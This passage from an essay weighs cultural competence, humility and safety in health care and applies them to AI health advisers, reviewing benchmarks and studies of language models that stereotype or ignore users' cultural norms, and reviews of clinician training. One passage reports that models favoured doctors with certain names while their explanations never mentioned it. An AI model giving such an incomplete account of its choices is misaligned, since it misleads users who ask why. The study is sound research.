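Schouler-Ocak and colleagues also responded to the charge that training can simplify and stereotype culture so much that it becomes institutional racism. They accepted that this could happen. For example, mental health staff in a Danish study of the Cultural Formulation Interview reported feeling distant from patients and uncomfortable with them, and sensed that they were treating them as "other." Schouler-Ocak and colleagues proposed changing the training rather than abandoning it. They recommended that teachers stop using "culture" to mean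 ethnicity, cover differences of gender, class and age within groups, and treat psychiatry as a culture with its own history, including its part in colonialism and Nazi crimes. They also recommended that institutions teach staff about racism, set up ways to report discrimination, and check whether the training itself stigmatizes anyone.

This is a reasonable answer to the criticism of bad courses, but it depends a lot on the people who run them. The guidance itself calls sleep disturbance a common symptom of depression "in the Black community," without saying which Black people it means. A careful clinician might take this as a reason to ask about sleep, but a hurried one might add it to a list of traits.

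The guidance gives patients less authority than Ramsden did. It recommends involving patients in designing services, but it describes cultural safety mainly as a feeling that sensitive care can produce in them. A hospital could follow much of this advice and still make the final judgment about its own care.

Specialists in New Zealand have come to recommend a similar combination. In *Why cultural safety rather than cultural competency is required*, Curtis, Jones and colleagues (2019) argued for moving from cultural competency to cultural safety, and the Medical Council replaced its statement on cultural competence with one on cultural safety that year. In 2025 Curtis and colleagues wrote that they had not intended one to replace the other and that doctors needed both. In their account, competence is about recognizing different beliefs and adjusting to them, while safety is about who has power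 and how it affects care.

### The developer as the institution

For an AI adviser, the institution is the company that develops the model. It chooses the training data, the values the model follows when a user hasn't stated any, and the people who evaluate its answers. A model can ask considerate questions and still give advice that suits only the people its developer had in mind, and the user can't change this by explaining themselves better.

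A developer's choices matter more than a single hospital's because they affect far more people. If the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT for health advice each day asked one question each, and a wrong default made one answer in a thousand bad, about 40,000 people would get a bad answer daily. A patient whom one doctor misjudges may do better with another, because doctors make different mistakes, but a user who starts a new conversation with the same model meets the same default. A developer can also correct an error for everyone at once, which no medical school can do.

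Structural competency would change what the AI asks and suggests. If Mrs. Jones wrote that she had stopped taking her pills, the AI could ask about side effects, cost and getting to the pharmacy before explaining again why blood pressure matters. It could mention that a generic may be cheaper and that some clinics offer telephone appointments. It can't give her a ride, and a list of local services is useless if they have closed. The developer should also examine its own structures, such as whether people who can't pay get a weaker model, or whether the model works worse in their language.

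Cultural safety would change who decides whether the model is good enough. A developer that wanted to apply it to a health adviser for Māori users, for instance, could proceed in this way:

1. Recruit Māori patients and caregivers of different ages and incomes, and pay them.
2. Let them help decide what counts as a failure before any testing starts.
3. Have them judge whether the answers were respectful and usable, while clinicians judge whether they were medically correct.
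4. Report the results separately for Māori users and for groups among them, so that a good average does not hide a bad result.
5. Publish what changed, and give the evaluators a way to object if nothing did.

Ordinary user ratings would not serve the same purpose. Pooled ratings mostly reflect the largest groups of users, and people who stop using the product after a bad answer leave no further ratings. Users may also rate an AI highly for agreeing with them. Comparing ratings by ethnicity would help, but the developer usually does not know a user's ethnicity and should not guess it from a surname. Asking volunteers to describe their own background avoids this problem, although people willing to test software may not be typical of their community.

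Clinicians are still needed because evaluators who care only about respect might approve unsafe advice. The sleeping pods worked because the Māori team accepted the medical evidence about bed-sharing and changed the remedy. Doctors who focused only on the risk to babies had already repeated a warning that many parents did not follow. The disputes of the 1990s are also a reason to publish the criteria, so that a developer or an evaluator can challenge a judgment that seems unfair.

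### Why matching a country's values is not enough

Some researchers and developers try to correct a model's defaults through cultural alignment, which means fitting its answers to a culture's measured values. They typically compare the model's answers with survey responses from a particular country. This can reveal a skewed default, such as a model used worldwide answering questions about family much as Americans do. But as a standard for good advice, cultural alignment has the weaknesses that critics found in cultural competence, and a few others.

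Tests of cultural alignment usually compare a model with a country's average, which mostly reflects the country's largest group. Māori make up less than a fifth of New Zealand's population, so a model fitted closely to the national average could get an excellent score while reproducing the assumptions Ramsden was trying to change. Measuring Māori separately would help, but it would not address disagreements among Māori, who may be as divided on some questions as the Korean Americans in Blackhall's survey were.

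Surveys also record what people said at one point in time, but Schouler-Ocak and colleagues describe culture as fluid and constantly contested. A young woman who asks an AI about an arranged marriage may be trying to decide whether she agrees with the majority around her. If the AI has learned to answer as that majority would, it repeats the view she is questioning.

A model's agreement with a values survey does not measure whether its advice helped anyone. A survey might find that many Māori parents approve of sharing a bed with a baby, and a model could match that answer without suggesting a safer way to do it. Developers can use such surveys to find questions where their model's defaults need checking, and then ask people from the communities concerned to judge the advice itself.

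## Whether AI models stereotype the people they advise

An AI adviser can mishandle a user's culture in two ways. It can impose a group norm on someone who rejects it, for example by telling a Vietnamese American woman to let her eldest son decide about her surgery after she has said she makes her own decisions. It can also ignore a norm the person has shown they follow, for example by urging a man to decide today when he has mentioned that he asks his parents about everything important.

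Critics of trait lists worried mostly about imposing cultural norms on people, while Cross and colleagues warned about cultural blindness, which ignores those norms. A test has to count both errors, because a model can avoid either one by always making the other. For example, a chatbot that never mentions family, religion or home remedies would get a perfect score on a test that measured only stereotyping.

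### What models assume when users give no clues

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT models' answers to values survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. When the prompt named no culture, the models' answers tended to resemble those of people in Western countries. Cultural prompting, which means instructing a model to answer as a member of a named culture, reduced the gap between the models' answers and people's answers for most countries but not all. These models are now old, and according to the paper, survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in everyday conversation.

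On everyday subjects, the culture that models assume by default is less clearly Western. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked models open questions about food, clothing and traditions without saying anything about the user. The models' suggestions came disproportionately from a few countries, including the United States and Italy but also Türkiye and China.

A model's default norms do little harm to users who share them. Other users get advice that initially ignores their norms and improves only if the model makes good use of what they tell it.

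### Sixty simulated patients

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that measures both errors. Its health version, CCBench-Health, has 60 simulated people, or personas, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The cultural norms come from Mosaica, a knowledge base that specialists compiled from interviews with the communities. The test doesn't assume that every member of a culture follows every norm, although a source like this could easily be used as a trait list.

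Each norm rests on one or more values. For instance, the Afghan norm that a person may hesitate to ask questions rests on politeness and respect for authority. The test assigns values to each persona at random. A persona who holds both values follows the norm and a persona who holds neither avoids it, so two Afghan personas can want opposite things from an adviser. A persona who holds only one is neutral, and the test leaves that norm out of the score.

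The personas never say where they are from, but each one reveals its norms in 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot, three of them about health or lifestyle. A persona might greet the chatbot with "Namaste," mention eating halal food, or explain that the family's elders make the decisions. Each persona then asks 52 questions that real people had posted on health forums, about subjects such as infections, addiction, diet and reproductive health. This gives 3,120 combinations of persona and question. For each norm that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how an answer should take it into account, then checked whether each tested model's answer followed the recommendation.

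The follow rate is how often the answers accommodated norms that the personas follow, so a low follow rate means that the model ignored norms. The avoid rate is how often the answers respected a persona's rejection of a norm, so a low avoid rate suggests that the model imposed norms. Varadarajan and colleagues combined the two rates with a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. When GPT-5.2 could read the earlier conversations, its follow rate was 6.5% and its avoid rate was 51.7%:

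2 × 6.5 × 51.7 ÷ (6.5 + 51.7) ≈ 11.5%

An ordinary average would be about 29%, which would hide how rarely the model accommodated anyone's norms. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a model can't score well by avoiding only one of the errors. The other four models did slightly worse than GPT-5.2, scoring between 4.9% and 10.9%.

Even the avoid rate of 51.7% looks better than it is, because GPT-5.2 did nearly as well when it knew nothing about the persona.

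| What GPT-5.2 received with the health question | Follow rate | Avoid rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The conversations and an instruction to look for cultural clues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A direct statement of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

Without the conversations, GPT-5.2 had no information that a persona rejected a norm. It left the norm out because it left most such norms out for everybody. Giving it 18 conversations improved its avoid rate by only 4.4 percentage points. Varadarajan and colleagues also concluded that models seem to resist stereotypes mainly because their usual answers contain so little that is specific to any culture.

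The result in the last row is harder to excuse because GPT-5.2 had a plain description of what the persona wanted, not just hints, and still accommodated only about one norm in five. The same description made the avoid rate worse for some other models. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 46.0% to 27.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 45.3% to 39.4%, while both models' follow rates rose above 23%. Perhaps a custom is more likely to turn up in the answer if it appears in the instructions, even as something the persona rejects. If so, adding cultural information to stop a model from ignoring norms may cause it to impose them.

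The more norms a persona followed, the less the answers suited them. Answers to Afghan personas were the worst, with low follow and avoid rates and an average combined score of 8.8%. Answers to Māori personas had the highest avoid rates, possibly because Māori words and customs are distinctive enough for a model to detect.

These percentages don't measure how often real users get unsuitable advice. The random draw may combine values in ways that few people do, and a language model helped write the personas' conversations. GPT-5.2 also graded its own answers. Two people annotated 50 responses and agreed with each other 74% of the time, while GPT-5.2's grades matched one annotator's 64% of the time and the other's 62%. Small differences between the models' scores therefore mean little.

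The follow rate may also be too strict a measure. A good answer about a rash doesn't need to mention elders, diet and modesty just because the patient cares about all three. This could explain part of the low follow rate, but not why GPT-5.2's avoid rate was nearly the same with and without the conversations.

### Adapting to the group instead of the person

A developer could give the model a short profile of each user instead of relying on hints in old conversations. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models use such profiles to adapt to the user's group rather than to the individual.

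One study used 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey, and had seven models answer 55 of the same questions. In one condition, the model had no information about the person. In another, it received a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation in which a simulated user with that profile asked for advice about careers or investments.

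Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own, where 1 is a perfect match. They also measured a homogenization rate, the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's real answers were. If the model's answers varied as much as those of real group members, the rate would be about 50%.

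With a profile, GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 80.8%, and its correlation with the real answers rose only from 0.58 to 0.61. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest rate, 83.2%. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rates to check that the groups themselves were responsible. For five of the seven models, the rates with the original labels were higher than chance would explain on all six attributes in the profile.

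A high homogenization rate does not by itself show that a model did something wrong. A profile contains very little about the individual for the model to preserve. Someone who knows only a person's group and has to answer on that person's behalf will usually do best by giving the group's typical answer, and this strategy would produce a homogenization rate near 100%.

But two of the results don't fit with careful guessing. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate when it received profiles (its correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.55), yet it still moved 69.4% of people toward their group's center. Five of the seven models also made the groups more different from one another than they were in the survey. Exaggerating the difference between old and young people, for example, doesn't improve predictions about either group.

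When GPT-5.1 received a conversation instead of a profile, its homogenization rate fell to 32.4%. The correlation fell too, to 0.54 after conversations about careers and 0.57 after conversations about investments. Both are lower than the 0.58 it achieved with no information. Its answers had moved away from the center of the group without moving closer to the person. Random answers could also produce a low homogenization rate.

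The conversations may have contained too little information, since someone who asks about index funds reveals little about their views on religion. Three of the other models, though, were more accurate with conversations than with no information. Zhong and colleagues also tested four models on 80 conversations between real people and chatbots. Three of them gave answers farther from the group's center than they had with a profile. Again, we can't tell from this whether the answers were closer to what those people thought.

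The result matters for chatbots that keep notes about their users. In a small experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a profile together with stored notes on values derived from the survey, and its homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They recommended that a chatbot's memory record what happened with the user rather than demographic labels. Labels such as "retired, Catholic, from Manila" amount to a short profile. If the chatbot instead records that the user twice asked whether her daughter could join the appointment, an adviser has information specific to her and can act on it without knowing her religion.

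### Names, hobbies and dialect

Most users never fill in a profile, but implicit personalization can start from as little as a first name. Pawar and colleagues took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries. They began questions about food, clothing and traditions with "My name is" and one of the names, then counted how often the answer favored the name's country.

Names from Japan, Korea and India had some of the strongest effects, with roughly 20% to 35% of answers favoring the name's country. Names from Canada and Sweden had little effect, and in some models they made suggestions from those countries less common than with no name. A second language model counted these answers, and it agreed with human judgments 91% of the time.

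Many names are used in more than one country. Jun is used in Japan, China and the Philippines, but the answers favored Japan 19.5% of the time, China 10.1% and the Philippines 2.8%. A Filipino man named Jun was about seven times as likely to get Japanese suggestions as Filipino ones. Pawar and colleagues also had models list the countries a name might come from and then choose one. For 92.5% of Canadian names, the models listed Canada but chose another country.

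Some people may enjoy a dinner suggestion based on the apparent origin of their name, and a wrong guess does little harm. The same kind of guess could do more harm in medical advice, for example if a model were vague about a cancer diagnosis because the patient had a Korean surname. Pawar and colleagues did not test medical questions.

Hobbies and favorite foods can have a similar effect. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations for three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In some, a simulated user asked about things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup or clothing design. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the user's apparent group from the model's internal activity.

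When users said nothing about race but discussed stereotypically Asian things, the probe's output was "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Asking the models would not have revealed this, because when users asked directly about their own race, gender, age or class, at most 2% of the answers named the stereotyped group. The inference appeared in other answers. Llama, for instance, filled a story about the user at a festival "from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop.

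Users could not always correct the model by saying who they were. In some conversations, the user first stated an identity, then discussed things associated with a different group. After white users discussed stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe detected the stereotyped group in Gemma more often than the stated one. In Llama, it detected the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The effect on the models' answers was smaller. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8% to 26.3% of answers.

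Neplenbroek and colleagues largely fixed this by adjusting the models' internal activity toward the identity the user had stated. When the user had not stated one, they adjusted it toward "no information" instead, but the models' answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. An adviser has a practical reason to ask users about their identity, because the answer can be used to correct the model.

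A model's response to names associated with a group may not show how it treats the group in general. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. In the health prompts, the user described symptoms and asked whether to get medical care. The prompts indicated that the user was Black or white through a first name, an earlier conversation, an explicit statement or the use of African American English. The researchers chose questions for which race should not affect the answer.

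The type of clue mattered more than the race it indicated. The resulting changes in the answers had a correlation of about 0.98 when Black and white users gave the same type of clue, but only about 0.66 when users of the same race gave different types. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, the model appeared to favor Black users with some clues and white users with others. About a third of the time, a researcher who relied on a single clue would have reached a conclusion that most of the clues contradicted.

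A model can give Black users different advice without inferring their race, because clues to race also change other features of the prompt. Dialect changes a question's grammar and formality, and an earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and introduces new topics. GPT-5.2 recognized 99% of Black users who stated their race but fewer than 10% of those who wrote in dialect. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Worse advice about chest pain can harm a user whether or not the model inferred her race.

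Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six kinds of clue to a user's identity across seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They found more agreement between the clues overall, but the choice of clue could still change the conclusion about bias. A developer that has tested its model only with names should not claim that the model treats groups equally.

### Whether medical recommendations change

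A model that learned from medical records and textbooks might undertreat some groups' pain, as doctors did in the emergency department that Tervalon and Murray-García described. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including different settings for how much a model reasoned before answering. The researchers gave the models written cases and changed only the patient's race and sex, which the prompt stated or indicated through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided about opioids.

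Young and Matthews compared patients of each race and sex with a white man who had the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases that a clinician wrote, no group's average pain rating differed from the white man's by more than 0.17 points. Six differences passed a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favored Black patients. Earlier researchers found significant differences between groups when they used the same cases with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Models seem to have improved in this respect.

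In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models returned that number every time, and the other two usually did. Copying the rating is not much of an assessment, but a model that does so cannot discount a patient's pain because of her ethnicity, as the nurse who dismissed a Latina patient's moans did.

The results on opioids are less certain. The smaller of the two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups. The tests also did not include dialect, which had changed answers in Tonneau and colleagues' work. The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's race did. For the same white man, the share of responses recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

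Other researchers have found that models' medical recommendations differ greatly between groups of patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different descriptions of the patient but the same clinical facts. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

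Giving a patient with a sprained ankle an unnecessary psychiatric referral imposes a belief about a group on an individual, just as the nurse's remark about pain did.

Similar problems have appeared in Chinese models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three and found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, which varied with the model and the task. Qwen, for example, suggested that women needed less pain medication. *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) simulated patients of different sexes, ages and ethnicities asking medical questions and found systematic differences in the language of the answers. This is weaker evidence of harm, because answers can use different words and still give equally good advice.

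These findings can be consistent with Young and Matthews's, because the researchers tested different decisions and groups. Young and Matthews also describe an earlier test of emergency triage, in which a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority but race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have worked harder to remove racial differences than differences based on other stigmas.

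AI models may even have overcorrected slightly. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models chose doctors with female, Black, Hispanic and South Asian names one to three percentage points more often than doctors with white men's names. The models' explanations never mentioned this preference, so a patient who asked why the AI had chosen a doctor would not have learned about it.

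A patient's ethnicity should not affect how much pain relief he gets for a broken leg, but if a diabetic patient has mentioned that he fasts during Ramadan, the advice he gets should take that into account. A model that ignored its patients' backgrounds entirely would do very well in Young and Matthews's test but have a follow rate close to zero in CCBench-Health.

### Older and newer models

OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series and Google Gemini 4, so GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer their makers' best models. The models that Neplenbroek and colleagues examined were small even when new. Young and Matthews's list includes a few recent models, such as Beam, which came out in October 2026, but the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on it are small or older.

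Some evidence suggests that newer models do better. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that newer models trained to follow instructions match human cultural patterns more closely than older ones. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the race of users who had given no clue to it, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 answered "white" nearly every time, while the more recent GPT-5.2 usually answered that it did not know.

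But GPT-5.2 also accommodated only 6.5% of the norms its users followed. A model can become more careful about guessing without getting better at using what people tell it. Larger models may not help either. MBZUAI reports that they are not reliably better at matching cultural patterns, and in both model families where Zhong and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model moved more people toward the center of their group.

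Developers can test a new model for both errors before they release it. Cost is not a good reason to skip these tests, since Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for all the commercial model responses in their study.

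## Whether competence or humility improves results

An AI, like a doctor or counselor, could pass every test for stereotyping and still give advice that helps nobody. Researchers have studied for more than two decades whether professionals get better results when they learn about cultures or approach clients humbly, and the answer depends on which results they measure.

### Four outcomes that can improve separately

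Most studies measure one or more of these:

1. What professionals know, including their attitudes and confidence.
2. How clients rate them, for example on respect or cultural skill.
3. The working alliance, which is the bond between therapist and client and their agreement on goals and tasks.
4. Health, such as symptoms, blood sugar or recovery from depression.

After a course on diabetes and Ramadan, a doctor may do better on a test, her Muslim patients may find her more respectful, and one of them may agree with her on a plan for fasting. His blood sugar could still fall dangerously low if he can't afford the new drug. A blunt doctor who gets the dose right may do more for his health but receive worse ratings. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, a study of Filipino clients and therapists, similarly points out that a therapy session can feel helpful while the client's problems remain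 as severe as before.

A gain in one outcome is therefore weak evidence of a gain in the next. For example, the nurse who dismissed a Latina patient's moans had taken a course and felt confident in her knowledge.

### What training changes

*Interventions to improve cultural competency in healthcare* (Truong, Paradies and Priest, 2014) summarized 19 earlier reviews. Most found moderate evidence that programs improved patients' access to care and professionals' knowledge and attitudes, but weaker evidence that patients did better. Many of the underlying studies relied on self-reports.

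The strictest review, Cochrane's *Cultural competence education for health professionals*, appeared the same year and included only trials that compared trained professionals with untrained ones. Its five trials, all randomized, involved 337 professionals and about 8,400 patients. At least 41% of the patients came from cultural or linguistic minorities.

| Outcome | What the trial measured | Result with training |
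|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Clinicians' awareness of racial differences in care at their own health center | 37% more likely to be aware, but possibly by chance |
| Client ratings | Satisfaction of 109 patients in the Netherlands | 14 percentage points higher, but possibly by chance |
| Client ratings | Patients' scores for their physicians' cultural competence (68 patients) | No clear difference |
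| Client ratings | Black women's perceptions of their counselors (28 women) | Much better |
| Understanding | Mutual understanding between the 109 Dutch patients and their doctors | Slightly better |
| Behavior | Attendance at planned counseling sessions (28 women) | About 1.5 times as likely |
| Health | Cholesterol targets among 2,699 Black patients with diabetes | 2 percentage points lower, but possibly by chance |
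| Health | Weight loss (68 patients) | No clear difference |

The groups of 28 and 68 are effective sample sizes, which are smaller than the actual numbers of patients because patients who share a professional tend to have similar results. With effective samples this small, the weight-loss trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The cholesterol trial is more informative. Its margin of error ran from 6 percentage points worse to 2 points better, so the training it tested probably did not help many patients reach their target.

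Cochrane rated most of this evidence as low quality. No trial measured harm, which is a serious gap because the main criticism of the training is that it teaches stereotypes. Data on satisfaction and attendance alone would not show whether some nurses had learned to discount their patients' pain.

Later reviews have found many more studies but have not settled whether training improves patients' health. Nikitara, Mba and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Cultural Competence in Diabetes Care*, found eight evaluations of training, all of which reported better attitudes or self-perceived competence. The gains often faded. Among dietitians, a measure of competence in consultations rose from 60% to 80% after training, but skills had declined two months later. After an Australian program on Aboriginal culture, participants' attitudes to cultural safety improved at first, then became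 worse than before the program.

One program in that review was followed by better blood sugar control. After pharmacists trained the staff, average HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over about three months, fell from 6.9 to 6.7 among Asian patients with diabetes, and from 8.0 to 7.65 among those whose diabetes was poorly controlled. But patients chosen for an unusually high reading tend to have a lower one next time even if their care doesn't change, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate this from the effect of training. Nikitara and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on patients' outcomes as low.

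A survey of 183 diabetes nurses shows why self-reports are a poor measure of competence. In the survey, 88.5% felt competent to care for diverse patients, yet 64% reported language difficulties with patients and 79% relied on social media for what they knew about other cultures.

*Cultural competency and inclusion training for healthcare professionals* (Beeston, Chitrakar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of training for practicing professionals. Seventeen reported short-term gains in knowledge, attitudes or behavior, but only four of the 21 had a comparison group. Only six followed participants beyond the period immediately after the course, and often few people replied. Some of these six found that participants had kept part of what they learned, while others found no lasting improvement.

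The randomized trials of training had mixed results for patients' satisfaction and found no effect on health. This makes it hard to accept the opening sentence of the 2026 European guidance by Schouler-Ocak and colleagues, which calls training "proven" to improve the quality and effectiveness of care and patients' satisfaction. The sentence cites no study. Of the 37 training programs in one review they used, 89% assessed attitudes and 81% assessed knowledge, the outcomes furthest from health.

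The evidence suggests that training usually improves professionals' knowledge or what they say about themselves for a while, and sometimes improves how they get along with patients. It does not show that training is useless. A few hours of training may not be enough to affect cholesterol, which also depends on drug prices and how much time patients have for appointments. Changes such as hiring interpreters may do more than a course, but these trials did not test them.

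### What clients' ratings can tell us

Psychotherapy researchers usually ask clients to rate their therapist and then check whether those who give higher ratings also report better results. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) pooled 18 studies of this kind. Clients' ratings of their therapist's cultural competence correlated at .75 with process measures, which included the working alliance, satisfaction and the impact of sessions. The ratings correlated at only .29 with improvement in symptoms.

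Studies of humility show the same pattern. *The effects of cultural humility on therapeutic alliance and psychotherapy outcomes* (2024) pooled 13 studies and found that clients' ratings of their therapist's humility correlated .66 with the alliance and .39 with outcomes. The client's race, gender and sexual orientation made no significant difference.

Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences in one score that goes along with differences in the other. The correlation between competence and outcome is 0.29, so the shared variance is 0.29 × 0.29, or about 8%.

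| Client's rating of the therapist | Shared variance with process or alliance | Shared variance with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural competence | 56% | 8% |
| Cultural humility | 44% | 15% |

So a straight-line relationship with these ratings leaves 85% to 92% of the variation in clients' improvement unexplained. The remaining 8% to 15% would still matter if it reflected a real effect. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .39 means about 63% of clients who rate their therapist above the median for humility also have above-median outcomes, compared with 37% of the other clients.

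The difference between .39 and .29 does not show that humility works better than competence, because the figures come from different sets of studies with different clients and questionnaires. A client may also find it hard to tell the two qualities apart, since a therapist who asks good questions about her religion could seem both humble and knowledgeable.

The correlations may also be too high. In the 2015 analysis, the average correlation was .67 in published studies and .28 in unpublished dissertations. Dissertations may use weaker methods, but a gap this large suggests that studies finding weak correlations often go unpublished.

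A more basic problem is that the same client often fills in all the questionnaires at the same time. A client who likes her therapist, or who is in a good mood, may give high marks for the therapist's humility, the alliance and her own progress. Suppose this general feeling accounts for 39% of the variation in clients' humility ratings and 39% of the variation in their outcome ratings, and the two ratings have nothing else in common. They would then have a correlation of .39 even if humility did no good.

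Ratings can agree this closely when culture is not involved. In *Patients’ perspective on the therapeutic relationship and session quality*, patients' ratings of the alliance correlated at .74 with their own ratings of the session's outcome. Overlapping questions raise the figures further. The humility scale includes a question about whether the therapist is open-minded, and a client who says yes will probably also report a good bond.

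Clients' recovery may also affect how they rate their therapists. A client whose depression has lifted may look back on her therapist as wise and respectful, while one who is still depressed may decide that the therapist never understood her background. If clients answer all the questionnaires on a single day, researchers can't tell whether the recovery or the good opinion came first.

The best available study that followed clients over several sessions, *Cultural Humility and Outcome Rating Scale* (2023), did not find what its researchers expected. Clients who generally saw their therapist as humbler did not have significantly better outcomes than other clients. Sessions in which a client rated the therapist as humbler than usual were associated with poorer outcome scores.

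Clients may notice humility most in the weeks when they bring up something painful, such as a family's rejection, and feel worse because of the subject, so this result doesn't mean that humility harms people. It also comes from only one study. But the pooled correlation would have led a therapist to expect the opposite, and the study came closer than most to testing whether humility leads to improvement.

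### Whether adapting the therapy helps

Researchers can test a culturally adapted therapy more easily than an attitude because they can randomly assign people to the therapy. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) covers 78 studies of such therapies, with 13,998 participants, 95% of whom were not of European American descent.

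People in adapted programs did better than those in the comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations, which means the average person in an adapted program would do better than about 75% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations for treatment but only 0.25 for prevention, where most people have few symptoms to begin with.

Most of these comparisons are weak evidence about adaptation itself. In 36% of the studies, the comparison group received no intervention, so the result combines the benefit of therapy with any benefit of adapting it. One was the trial with Cambodian refugees that used the image of a turning lotus. It could show that the whole treatment helped, but not that the lotus or the discussion of wind attacks added anything. Hall and colleagues also noted that cognitive behavioral therapy probably treats post-traumatic stress better than muscle relaxation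 does, even without adaptation, so comparing an adapted version with muscle relaxation wouldn't isolate the effect of adapting it.

To isolate the effect of the adaptation, researchers must compare the adapted therapy with the same therapy in its original form. Only 13% of the studies, or about ten, did this. In those studies, clients who received the adapted version did better by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, which would put the average client ahead of about 70% of those who received the original. This is the best evidence that using cultural knowledge can improve health outcomes.

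The evidence for culturally adapted therapy has two weaknesses. First, Hall and colleagues found signs that studies with poor results had gone unpublished. They calculated that it would take 1,055 studies with no effect to make the overall result negligible, but that figure covers all 78 studies, not just the ten or so that matter most here. Second, adaptations change several things at once. Half of the American studies offered therapy in a language other than English, and clients may improve simply because they understand their therapist.

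Other reviews are less favorable. *A two-way street*, a 2013 paper on adapting mental health treatments, listed earlier meta-analyses with effects from 0.21 to 0.46 against mixed comparison groups. In *Culturally Responsive Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Ethnically Diverse Populations* (2023), Huey and colleagues focused on randomized trials and concluded that cognitive behavioral therapy works for ethnic minorities, that support for adapting it is mixed, and that hardly any trials have tested cultural training for the therapists who deliver it. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, a paper on therapy with Asian American families, reports that only a few studies found adapted treatments more effective than standard ones. It also warns that an adaptation can make a treatment worse, for example by removing the part that worked.

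Most newer trials still make a weak comparison, testing adapted therapy against a waiting list or usual care. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 randomized trials with 4,787 people, and 12 of the trials made this comparison. Adapted therapy reduced anxiety and physical symptoms, but its effects on depression and post-traumatic stress were not statistically significant. The review excluded another 21 eligible studies because they reported their statistics too poorly.

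Beck Institute's *Culturally Adapted CBT Shows Superior Outcomes for Depression and Anxiety* is more positive, based on a 2026 review of reviews. The institute trains therapists in this method, so it has an interest in the result, but its article also says researchers still need to find out which adaptations produce the benefit. A clinic with a small budget needs to know which ones do, because translating materials and redesigning treatment have very different costs.

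A 2006 meta-analysis found that programs in clients' native language were twice as effective as those in English, and that programs for one cultural group were four times as effective as those open to several. The comparisons were between different studies, so other differences between those studies may explain the results. Still, they suggest that language deserves attention first, and that "culturally sensitive" therapy aimed at everyone may not do much.

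### Matching clients with therapists of the same ethnicity

A clinic can hire therapists who belong to a group instead of teaching other therapists about it. The 2006 result comes from the summary in *A Review of Reviews Assessing Patient–Provider Racial and Ethnic Concordance* (Jackson, Apilado and Pérez Koehlmoos, 2025), which covered ten reviews related to ethnic matching in mental health care.

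The results were mixed. The largest of the ten reviews, with 154 studies, found that clients improved about equally whether their therapist shared their race or ethnicity or not. A review of 33 studies found that matching generally made no difference to communication after adjusting for other factors. Another review found that matching made young people less likely to drop out of treatment, but an older one found no meaningful effect on whether clients left after the first session.

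Black clients were the main exception. In the review of 154 studies, matching had larger effects for them than for other groups on preferences, perceptions of the therapist and outcomes. A Black client who has experienced racism from professionals may reasonably find it easier to trust a Black therapist. If so, the benefit comes more from trust than from knowledge of customs, and training would not enable a white therapist to provide it.

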